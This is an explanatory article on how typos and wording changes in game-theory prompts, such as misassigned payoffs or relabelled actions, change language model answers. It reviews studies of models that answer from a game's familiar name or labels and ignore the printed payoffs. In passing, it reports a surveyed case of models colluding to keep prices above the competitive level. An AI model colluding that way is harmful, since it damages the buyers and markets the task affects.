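# How small errors and wording changes in game-theory prompts alter language model answers

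## Games, payoffs and what counts as a small error

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. In the last few years, researchers have given its textbook problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They describe a game in ordinary English and ask the model to analyse or play it. People writing these questions, called prompts, sometimes mistype a digit, swap two labels or assign a payoff to the wrong player. They also reword prompts on purpose, believing that the game stays the same. In both cases the model's answer may change, and it takes some care to tell whether it should.

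Here is a short prompt with one slip in it.

> Row and Column play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1.
> If only Column defects, Row gets 0 and Column gets 5. If only Row defects, Row gets 0 and Column gets 5. What should Row do?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects alone gets 5 points. The writer got this right for Column, but when Row defects alone, the 5 points go to Column instead. "Defect" is the textbook answer and probably the one the writer had in mind. With the payoffs as written, though, Row's best choice depends on what Column does. A careful assistant might also reply that one of the payoffs looks like a typing mistake and that the answer depends on it. Each of these replies has some merit, and choosing among them takes a little theory.

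### The game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a story in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating, and confessing counts as defecting. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent. The same game can be written with points instead of prison terms in a payoff matrix, a table showing what each player receives for every combination of choices. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

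| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have conventional names: T for the temptation to defect alone (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, so the numbers can vary between papers. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, use 5, 3, 1 and 0 and call the matrix classic. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use 6, 4, 2 and 1.

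A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given action by the other player. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is Row's best response in both cases, so it is a dominant action, meaning one that gives a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the other player does. The matrix is symmetric, so defecting is dominant for Column too. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing only their own, because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would rise from 3 to 5.

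Row compared 5 with 3 and 1 with 0, and did not use Column's payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that, in games where the two players have different payoffs, none of the conditions for a dilemma involves comparing one player's payoffs with the other's. Georgousis and colleagues formally define a two-player game as the players, a set of actions for each, and a function for each that assigns a payoff to every pair of actions. The definition does not include names, story, currency or the order of the options. These are part of the presentation, and changing them does not change the game as long as the payoffs stay attached to the same actions.

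In a repeated game, the same players use the same payoff matrix in every round, see what happened in earlier rounds, and add up their points. If a player defects now, the other may stop cooperating later, so defecting every time is no longer the obvious strategy unless both know which round is the last.

### The prompt and the reply

A prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the model received a new prompt for every move. It contained the rules, the payoff matrix, the chance that the match would end after the current round, the history of play against the current opponent, and an instruction to give reasons and then a single letter, C or D. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) used simpler prompts in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. They described each matrix in a few sentences of rules, called the options F and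 J so that no word would hint at the right choice, and asked for a one-token answer.

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and models write one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce opposite moves on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour the most likely token. Suppose a model has to answer with one letter and at temperature 1 gives D a probability of 70 percent and C the other 30. The probability of D rises to about 77 percent at temperature 0.7 and about 94 percent at 0.3. At 0 the software picks the most likely token, so the answer is D practically every time.

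All four temperature settings occur in real experiments. Ong (*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, 2026) left OpenAI's GPT-4o at its default temperature of 1.0 and ran the open model Mistral-Nemo-Instruct at the recommended 0.3. Payne and Alloui-Cros used 0.7 for their more advanced OpenAI model and for Anthropic's Claude, while Akata and colleagues used 0. Two studies of the same game may therefore report different action rates (the share of valid replies that choose a given action) because of temperature alone.

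Variation between replies to an identical prompt is sampling noise, and it makes a single reply weak evidence. Ong collected 20 replies for each condition, but if the true rate of a choice is 70 percent, 20 replies will quite often show 60 or 80 percent. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found almost no noise in some cases. It collected 40 replies to each version (a particular wording and layout) of its prompts about matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. When the payoffs favoured one action, Gemma 4, reasoning before it answered, made the same choice in all 40 replies to 65 of 72 versions. An experimenter who can see the model's probabilities may not need to sample. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a game in which players repeatedly choose between taking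 and passing, and measures the chance of taking by the probability of the corresponding token.

Reading off a probability in this way is simplest when the model answers immediately. Many experiments instead ask for written reasoning first, usually with a phrase such as "think step by step", and some models produce it unasked. The reasoning becomes part of the text the model continues from, so it can change the answer. Some of the randomness also moves into the reasoning. A response that opens with a sentence about building trust may end with a different letter from one that opens with a sentence about avoiding exploitation. Ong ran every prompt with and without a reasoning step, so the effect of that step can be measured.

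### Three kinds of change

A *same-game change* alters the wording, order, labels or number scale without changing the players' incentives. Akata and colleagues reversed the order of the options, replaced the letters with numbers or other letters, and stated the payoffs in points, dollars or coins. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies every payoff by 0.1 or by 10. The model's choice should stay the same after such changes, apart from sampling noise.

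"Stay put" refers to the action and its payoffs, whatever the action is called. Ong swapped the prison terms attached to "cooperate" and "defect", so that two defectors served one year each and two cooperators served three. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but "cooperate" is now the tempting option. A model that follows the payoffs should keep its underlying choice and change the word, so if it answers "defect" 20 percent of the time under the standard prompt, it should do so 80 percent of the time under the flipped one. This prediction does not depend on which move is right, a matter open to argument in the first round of a repeated game.

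Some wording changes are harder to classify. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) presents a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in plain, moralised and risk-centred framings, and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also compares framings of a single payoff matrix. The points are the same in every framing, but moral language could reasonably be taken as information about what the questioner wants, so a model that cooperates more after reading it has not clearly made a mistake. An explicit goal removes most of this doubt, as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's prompts, which told the model to maximise its total score. Prompts that use prison terms also need to make the goal clear, because larger numbers are worse, and Ong's prompts state that fewer years are better.

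A *game-changing error* alters the incentives, so the analysis should follow the new payoffs. Even an error that looks small on the page can do this. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes four different games in the same English sentences and changes only the points. Swapping the 0 and the 1 in its prisoner's dilemma produces Snowdrift, in which cooperating is the best response to a defector. Swapping the 5 and the 3 instead produces Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is the best response to a cooperator. Mistyping the chance that a match ends after each round also changes the game, even if every payoff is correct. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which that chance was 10, 25 or 75 percent. At 75 percent, the average match lasts little more than one round, which leaves hardly any future in which to retaliate.

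The writer of a prompt seldom notices an error that changes which game the prompt describes. The answer key, the answer that the experimenter counts as correct, is still based on the intended game, so a model that answers correctly for the payoffs as written is marked wrong.

A *contradictory statement* is a prompt whose parts describe different games, such as prose that disagrees with the table beside it. No analysis can follow both, so a good answer points out the conflict. It may also explain what each reading would imply, which is more useful to the questioner than only refusing to choose. The reply format must allow such an answer. If a model can reply only with a single letter, its failure to mention a contradiction is not evidence that it missed one.

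The prompt about Row and Column is both a game-changing error and a contradictory statement. Its payoffs alone form a coherent but lopsided game, in which Row should cooperate if Column cooperates and defect if Column defects. But the opening sentence calls the game a prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs do not fit that name. The best reply is therefore that the name and payoffs do not match, that Row should defect if the 5 was meant for Row, and that otherwise Row's choice depends on Column's. Deleting the words "a prisoner's dilemma" would remove the contradiction and leave the lopsided game. A one-word reply of "Defect" is the hardest to judge, because the model may have corrected the error without mentioning it, or may have relied on the famous name and ignored the payoffs.

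### What rests on the answers

A puzzle about points matters because people use models for more than puzzles. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, survey studies in which models negotiate, bid in auctions and set prices, in one case colluding to keep prices above the competitive level. Other systems in the survey use a model to translate a verbal description into a formal game for a separate program to solve. If the description misattributes a payoff and the model copies the error, the program produces an exact solution to the wrong game. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) places AI agents in roles that rely on sustained cooperation with people, and counts failed advice and stalled bargaining among the harms when cooperation breaks down. The most extreme uses are military, and Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame involving language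 models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit.

Researchers also use language models in place of human subjects. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that experiments with people require recruitment, scheduling and payment, while simulated participants can be generated in far larger numbers. But a small error in the prompt template affects every simulated participant, so a larger sample does not average it out.

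Researchers and journalists draw conclusions about models' character from such prompts. Payne and Alloui-Cros call Google's Gemini models "strategically ruthless" and Claude the most forgiving reciprocator. Akata and colleagues found GPT-4 unforgiving. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) described Claude as a "calculating hawk" and Gemini as a "madman" after simulated nuclear crises, but warned that the results do not carry over to the real world. League and Dawson ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed states, and they answer the question in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), with "We don't know." *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) raises the more general question of what a model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of.

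A model's behavior in these games may be evidence about the prompt. Akata and colleagues repeated their game with other labels, units and option orders, and GPT-4 was still reluctant to forgive. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave every model the same prompt, which makes the comparison between models fair but cannot show whether Gemini would still look ruthless, or Claude forgiving, under another wording. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* always labels the options A and B and lists A first, and it reports that the effect of this choice is unresolved.

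## Working out what an error changes in the game

In a game with two players and two actions each, a reader can check by hand in a few minutes whether a misprint has changed the game. The first step is to copy the payoffs into a matrix exactly as the prompt gives them, without correcting anything or relying on the game's name. The next is to mark the best responses, which are Row's higher payoff in each column and Column's higher payoff in each row. If a player's marks all fall on one action, that action is dominant, and any cell with both players' marks is a Nash equilibrium. The last step is to do the same for the intended matrix and compare the results.

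Marking the best responses takes four comparisons, two for each player. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gives the higher payoff in all four. In a game played once, a misprint changes the best responses only if it reverses one of these comparisons or turns it into a tie.

### Payoffs credited to the wrong player

If a writer puts Column's payoff first in every cell instead of Row's, the cells with equal payoffs stay the same, but the other two swap contents.

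| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row now gets 3 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Both of Row's comparisons have reversed, and so have Column's, so cooperating is dominant for both players and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The game is no longer a dilemma, and "cooperate" is the right answer.

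Swapping the payoffs in only one cell, where Row cooperates and Column defects, has a stranger result.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row's best response is to defect against a cooperator (5 instead of 3) and to cooperate with a defector (5 instead of 1). Column's best response is to match Row's choice, which brings 3 or 1 instead of 0. Row therefore gains by switching whenever their choices match, and Column gains by switching whenever they differ, so the game has no equilibrium in pure choices (choices made with certainty).

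It does have an equilibrium in which both players randomise. A player is willing to randomise only if both actions have the same expected payoff, so each player's probabilities must make the *other* player indifferent. Let p be the probability that Row cooperates. Column then expects 3p from cooperating and 1 − p from defecting, and these are equal when

3p = 1 − p, so p = 1/4.

Let q be the probability that Column cooperates. Row expects 3q + 5(1 − q) from cooperating and 5q + 1(1 − q) from defecting, and these are equal when

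5 − 2q = 1 + 4q, so q = 2/3.

Row therefore cooperates a quarter of the time and Column two thirds of the time. If Column mixes in these proportions, both actions give Row the same expected payoff, so neither reply is a mistake and no single letter can serve as the answer key. An experimenter could only check whether the model, playing Row, cooperates in about 25 percent of many replies, and a model that answers with one letter at temperature 0 cannot produce that rate.

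In the faulty prompt that introduced Row and Column, the swap was in the other unequal cell, where only Row defects. This reverses the roles, so Row cooperates with probability 2/3 and Column with probability 1/4.

### A wrong digit

Suppose the payoff for mutual cooperation reads 6 instead of 3 for both players. Cooperating is now the best response to a cooperator (6 against 5), while defecting is still the best response to a defector (1 against 0), so neither player has a dominant action. The game has two pure equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row expects 6q from cooperating and 1 + 4q from defecting, so Row should cooperate if q is above one half. "Defect" is still a defensible answer, but only if there is a reason to expect Column to defect.

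If the 6 appears only in Row's payoff, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, but the usual argument for it fails because Row no longer has a dominant action. Column still has one, because Column's payoffs are correct, so Row can predict that Column will defect and should defect in response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of game a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, because the argument now requires Row to know Column's payoffs and that Column is rational.

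An experimenter who scores only the final letter will miss this change. A model that writes "defection is dominant for both players" gets full marks despite making a false statement about the printed matrix. The error can also affect the letter if the prompt includes other information about Column. For example, if the prompt describes Column as having usually cooperated in the past, Row has some reason to cooperate too, which Row would not have in a correctly printed one-shot dilemma.

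### Errors in the other player's payoffs

A player with a dominant action can ignore the other player's payoffs, and so can ignore misprints in them. Zwillinger and San Clemente (2023), in *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game*, studied how much such errors cost across a whole class of games. Their motivating example, which they take from Steven Brams, is President Carter's misjudgement of Khomeini's preferences during the Iranian hostage crisis. (On the rankings they print, Carter has a dominant action, so in a single simultaneous game the misjudgement would not have changed what he did.)

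Zwillinger and San Clemente went through all 78 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1, the worst, to 4, the best, without ties. Player 1 knows their own ranking but may be wrong about player 2's. Player 2's true ranking either matches what player 1 believes or differs from it by one switch of neighbouring ranks (1 with 2, 2 with 3, or 3 with 4). For each game, they computed player 1's payoff and compared it with the payoff under full information. They did this under four assumptions, which differ in whether player 1 allows for a possible switch and whether player 2 expects player 1 to do so.

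According to their table of results, player 1's payoff stays the same in 44 of the 78 games under three of the assumptions. Under the fourth, in which player 1 is sure of the ranking and player 2 wrongly expects caution, it stays the same in 56. The mistake therefore changes player 1's payoff in 34 games (44 percent) under the first three assumptions and in 22 games (28 percent) under the fourth.

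The paper's conclusion reverses these figures, giving 44 games in which player 1 always does worse and 22 in which nothing changes. The table is more credible because its averages fit its counts. For example, its average loss of 1.8676 under the first assumption is 63.5 points divided by 34 games. The conclusion also lists the prisoner's dilemma among the games in which player 1 always does worse, although defecting is dominant there, so no belief about player 2 could make another action better.

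When player 1 is sure of the wrong ranking and player 2 knows this, the average loss in the affected games is about 1.87 points. Averaged over all 78 games, the loss is about 0.81 points, or 23 percent of the average full-information payoff of 3.48. Zwillinger and San Clemente report a 54 percent loss because they compare the 1.87 for the affected games with that payoff. If player 1 allows for a possible switch and player 2 knows it, the average loss in the affected games falls to 0.96 points. These measures are rough, since the difference between a first and a second choice may be large or trivial.

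### A misprint that matters only in repeated play

Printing 50 instead of 5 reverses none of the four comparisons. Defecting is still dominant and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, so a model asked about a single round should answer as before. In a repeated game, however, the size of the gain matters because a player has to weigh a gain now against losses later.

The standard calculation assumes that both players follow a strategy called grim, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Let δ be the probability that the game continues after each round. A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and P from then on, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

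R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the same threshold as g/(1 + g), where g = (T − R)/(R − P) and T − R is the gain from defecting on a cooperator. The threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, with the correct payoffs and 47/49, or about 0.96, with the misprint. Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments used continuation probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. The first two are high enough for grim to sustain cooperation in the correct game, but none would be high enough in the misprinted one.

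The 50 also violates 2R > T + S, a second condition that, as Dal Bó and Fréchette note, researchers often add to the definition of the dilemma. Without it, players can do better by taking turns to defect than by cooperating in every round. In the misprinted game, turn-taking brings each player an average of 25 points a round instead of 3. The threat of permanent defection easily sustains this arrangement. A player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now and 50 in the next round, and does at least as well by continuing to take turns whenever 50δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/49. A model that alternates between C and D may therefore look erratic to an experimenter who has the ordinary dilemma in mind, even though taking turns earns far more points in this game than steady cooperation.

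People also respond to the threshold, though imperfectly. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants from 15 papers. In the seventh repeated game that participants played, about 49 percent cooperated in the first round when δ was high enough to sustain cooperation, and about 14 percent when it was not. A misprint that moves a game across the threshold would therefore spoil a comparison between a model's cooperation rate and the human rate.

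The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the formula, because a player who is certain that the other follows grim never expects to receive it. Real players are less certain. A stricter test asks whether grim is worthwhile for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to follow grim or to defect always. If it is, cooperation is called risk dominant, and the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

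With the correct payoffs, the risk-dominance threshold is 0.6. If −5 appears in place of 0, that threshold rises to 0.8, but the one-shot answer and the first threshold do not change. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied the sucker's payoff in laboratory games with a continuation probability of 0.75, between those two values. Participants cooperated more when the sucker's payoff was higher, whether or not they could communicate.

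Payoff errors can also affect an experiment's design. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) calculates a minimum continuation probability for cooperation from the payoffs of its repeated games. A wrong payoff in such a calculation would lead experimenters to misjudge which matches give players enough reason to cooperate.

### Playing against a copy

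The calculations for a single round assume that the other player's action is independent of the player's own. That assumption is doubtful if the prompt describes the other player as an exact copy of the model, since a copy that reads the same prompt will presumably make the same choice. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected effects, and the player's choice has no effect on what the copy does. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome given that the player takes it, so what the choice reveals about the copy also matters.

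In the correctly printed dilemma, the two theories disagree. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because it is the dominant choice. Evidential decision theory treats only the cells with matching choices as possible, so it recommends cooperating, since mutual cooperation gives 3 points and mutual defection gives 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the same disagreement for two players who are likely to act alike. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) connects the dilemma with Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a visible thousand dollars but receives a million only if a predictor foresaw that the player would leave the thousand. A replica of the player, placed in the same situation, can serve as the predictor.

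Suppose the writer puts Column's payoff first in every cell. Cooperating becomes dominant, so causal decision theory switches from defecting to cooperating. Evidential decision theory still recommends cooperating, because the cells with matching choices have not changed. If the writer instead swaps the 3 and the 1, Row compares 1 with 5 and 0 with 3. Defecting is still dominant, so causal decision theory still recommends it, but mutual defection now has a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, so evidential decision theory switches to defecting. After either error, both theories recommend the same action, so an experimenter can no longer infer from a model's choice which theory it favours.

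The printed 50 makes no difference against an exact copy, because neither player can defect alone, but it matters if the copy is imperfect. Let r be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Under evidential decision theory, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating is better if r is above 5/7, or about 0.71. With 50 in place of 5, r has to be above 50/52, or about 0.96. A prompt that says only "another instance of you" doesn't determine r, because sampling noise can lead two instances to choose differently.

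The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and his colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created DTBench, a benchmark of questions about situations of this kind. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counts 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and guessing at random would get 40 percent right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as what a model recommends in Newcomb's problem, the puzzle with the predictor. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the 407 correctly. A second expert had checked every question, so this score shows how well the model reasons about carefully stated problems, not how it handles misprinted ones.

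In a game against a copy, the answer to "What does causal decision theory recommend?" follows from the matrix, but "What should you do?" has an answer only if the answer key also specifies a decision theory.

| Error in the 5, 3, 1, 0 matrix | Effect on the analysis | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both unequal cells credit the payoffs to the wrong players | Cooperating becomes dominant | Cooperate instead of defecting |
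| Only the cell where Row cooperates and Column defects has its payoffs swapped | No equilibrium in pure choices | Row cooperates with probability 1/4, Column with 2/3 |
| 6 instead of 3 for both players | No dominant action, two pure equilibria | Cooperate if the other player is more likely than not to cooperate |
| 6 instead of 3 for Row only | Row has no dominant action; mutual defection is still the only equilibrium | Row still defects, if Column is rational |
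| 50 instead of 5, one round | None | Defect, as before |
| 50 instead of 5, repeated play | Threshold for sustaining cooperation by grim rises from 0.5 to about 0.96 | Steady cooperation needs a much longer expected match; taking turns pays more |
| −5 instead of 0, repeated play | Risk-dominance threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | Cooperating needs more confidence in the other player or a longer expected match |
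| Both unequal cells credit the payoffs to the wrong players, against an exact copy | Causal recommendation changes; evidential one does not | Cooperate on both theories |
| 3 and 1 swapped, against an exact copy | Evidential recommendation changes; causal one does not | Defect on both theories |

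## Testing whether a model follows altered payoffs and labels

Finding the best action in an altered game takes only a few comparisons of payoffs, and famous games are a good way to test whether a language model makes them. The standard advice about the prisoner's dilemma appears many times in training data, so a model can answer the usual version sensibly without using the payoffs in the prompt. If an experimenter changes the payoffs or renames the actions, the payoffs in the prompt and the standard advice can lead to different answers, and the model's reply may show which it used.

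One altered prompt is seldom enough, as Ong's flipped prisoner's dilemma illustrates. The entries are years in prison, so smaller numbers are better.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A serves three years for cooperating and five for defecting. If B defects, A goes free by cooperating and serves one year for defecting. "Cooperate" is therefore the dominant action. A model that replies "cooperate" may have derived this from the payoffs, or it may be repeating the usual advice to cooperate in the first round of a repeated game.

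Testing whether a model follows the payoffs requires comparing its answers to the altered prompt with its answers to the standard one. If it follows the payoffs, its rates of "defect" under the two prompts should add up to 1.

### The same dilemma in three wordings

Ong ran this comparison on GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo with three wordings. In the first, the model is told that it is playing an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the second, it is told only that it is playing "a game", but the players are still prisoners who cooperate or defect. In the third, two competitors choose X (in place of "cooperate") or Y (in place of "defect") and lose dollars. Every prompt describes a repeated game in which no rounds have been played yet, and Ong counted only the first move. Ong tested both models on two payoff matrices with all three wordings, with and without a reasoning step, and ran each of the 24 resulting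 conditions 20 times.

| Wording | Model | Reasoning step | "Defect" or Y, standard | Flipped, if the model follows the payoffs | Flipped, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | Both | With and without | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Name removed | GPT-4o | With | 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Name removed | GPT-4o | Without | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Name removed | Mistral-Nemo | With | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Name removed | Mistral-Nemo | Without | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
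| Neutral | GPT-4o | With | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | GPT-4o | Without | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Neutral | Mistral-Nemo | With | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Neutral | Mistral-Nemo | Without | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

(A rate of 0.11 is impossible with 20 replies. Two out of 18 or 19 would round to it, so one or two replies may have been invalid.)

When the prompt named the game, all 160 replies were "cooperate". Half of them were answers to the flipped matrix, where "cooperate" is the selfish move. In the reasoning excerpts that Ong prints, the models justify this choice by tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. So in the flipped game they chose the selfish move while describing a cooperative strategy. An experimenter who recorded only the word would have reported full cooperation in both games.

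When the prompt no longer named the game, GPT-4o began to answer "defect" under the flipped matrix, though less often than the payoffs required. Mistral-Nemo hardly changed until the prompt also dropped the words "cooperate" and "defect". GPT-4o may have relied partly on the name of the game, while Mistral-Nemo may have been responding to the ordinary meanings of the action words, which make "cooperate" sound better than "defect". Ong's conditions cannot fully separate these influences because no prompt combines the game's name with neutral labels. The neutral wording also replaces prison with money, so the change in labels may not explain all of the improvement.

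### A matrix half copied and half remembered

One of GPT-4o's replies shows how a familiar game can affect the model's analysis. Given the second wording and the flipped matrix, the model called the game a version of the prisoner's dilemma, although the prompt did not. It correctly restated the payoffs for mutual cooperation (three years each) and mutual defection (one year each). For the other two cells, it gave the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, in which a lone defector goes free and the cooperator serves five years.

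| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

The prompt was consistent, but the model assigned the payoffs in two cells to the wrong players. Ong writes that this mistake caused the model to choose "cooperate". The payoffs in the model's summary don't support that explanation. If B cooperates, A serves three years for cooperating and none for defecting. If B defects, A serves five years for cooperating and one for defecting. Defecting is therefore dominant, and mutual defection is also better for both players than mutual cooperation, so there is no dilemma left. A model that reasoned from this summary would have answered "defect", so something else must have contributed to the choice, most likely the remembered advice to start by cooperating.

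### Earlier tests with swapped payoffs

In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 preferred the letter U to the letter V whatever the payoffs. In their game, the opponent has a dominant action, Y, and the player should work this out and respond with V. To cancel the preference for U, they swapped the payoffs of U and V in ten of the 20 runs and reported the accuracy over all 20.

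Pooling the runs balances a label preference but also hides it. A model that always answers "U" scores exactly 50 percent, and a model that guesses scores 50 percent on average. GPT-3.5 scored 50 percent on one of the four matrices, and the pooled figure cannot show whether it was guessing or favoring a label. A preference for one letter cannot explain GPT-4's errors. When Fan and colleagues asked it directly for an action, it was right in at most 10 percent of runs on every matrix, so it must have been wrong in at least 80 percent of runs in each arrangement.

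*Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) reports GPT-4o's choices in a stag hunt separately for each labelling of the options. In this game, hunting the stag gives the highest payoff if both players do it, while hunting the hare is safer. With hare as option A and stag as option B, GPT-4o chose the stag in all 400 games when it answered immediately and in 95 percent when it reasoned first. With the labels swapped, it chose the hare in 75 percent of games when it answered immediately and in all of them when it reasoned first. GPT-4o mostly chose option B under both labellings, so a researcher who tested only one would have mistaken this pattern for an attitude to risk.

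In their main experiment, Herr and colleagues varied the order of the labels, the payoffs attached to them and the goals that the prompt gave the two players. They tested four models without naming the games, with 100 runs of each setup. When GPT-3.5 answered immediately in the stag hunt, it chose A 67 percent of the time if A came first in the prompt and never if B did. GPT-4o tended to choose the option listed second. In the same prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4-Turbo tended to choose the action with the highest possible joint gain, while Llama-3-8B tended to choose the one with the highest possible gain for itself. GPT-4o's average performance fell by 34 percent when its biases favoured an answer that did not fit the stated goals.

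### Newer models in relabelled and re-paid games

Georgousis and colleagues ran a broader version of the test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 6 points for defecting alone, 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating alone. One variant changes only the action names, to "stag" and "hare". Another keeps "cooperate" and "defect" but swaps the top two payoffs, which makes the game a stag hunt in which mutual cooperation earns 6 points each and defecting alone earns 4. A third changes both the names and the payoffs. The researchers told the models to maximise their points and never named the game.

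Each match lasted 16 rounds. Players that took a majority vote over three sampled answers played two matches against each opponent, and the others played five. The opponents were copies of the same model and a few simple programs.

Two captions in the paper by Georgousis and colleagues appear to be swapped. In the results captioned as changing only the labels, models that cooperate in every round score 96 points, or 6 a round. Mutual cooperation earns 6 only with the stag hunt's payoffs, so these must be the results for the variant that changes both labels and payoffs. In the results captioned as changing both, full cooperation scores 64 points, or 4 a round, which matches the dilemma's payoffs. The swap affects the paper's conclusions that renaming the actions made models more cooperative towards the programs, and that changing names and payoffs together brought back the behaviour of the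 ordinary dilemma. With the captions exchanged, the models' behaviour follows the payoffs in both cases.

The next table shows how often models cooperated when playing against copies of themselves without being asked to reason. It classifies the results by payoffs and counts "stag" as cooperation.

| Model | Dilemma payoffs, usual names | Dilemma payoffs, stag and hare | Stag hunt payoffs, usual names | Stag hunt payoffs, stag and hare |
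|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (both modes), Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mistral Large | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Georgousis and colleagues treat the perfect stag hunt scores of Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama as evidence that these models responded to the new incentives. But the same models also cooperated in every round of the ordinary dilemma. Cooperation can be sensible in both repeated games, so the models may have understood both, but their unchanged behaviour doesn't show that they did. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking responded most clearly to the payoffs, defecting in the dilemma under either set of names and mostly cooperating in the stag hunt. Its stag hunt rate was 0.6 with the usual names and 1.0 with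 the others, but the rate with the usual names varied greatly between the five matches, so the difference is weak evidence that the names mattered.

DeepSeek R1 mostly defected in every variant. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium in a stag hunt, so this is not an error in itself, but it earns each player 2 points a round instead of 6.

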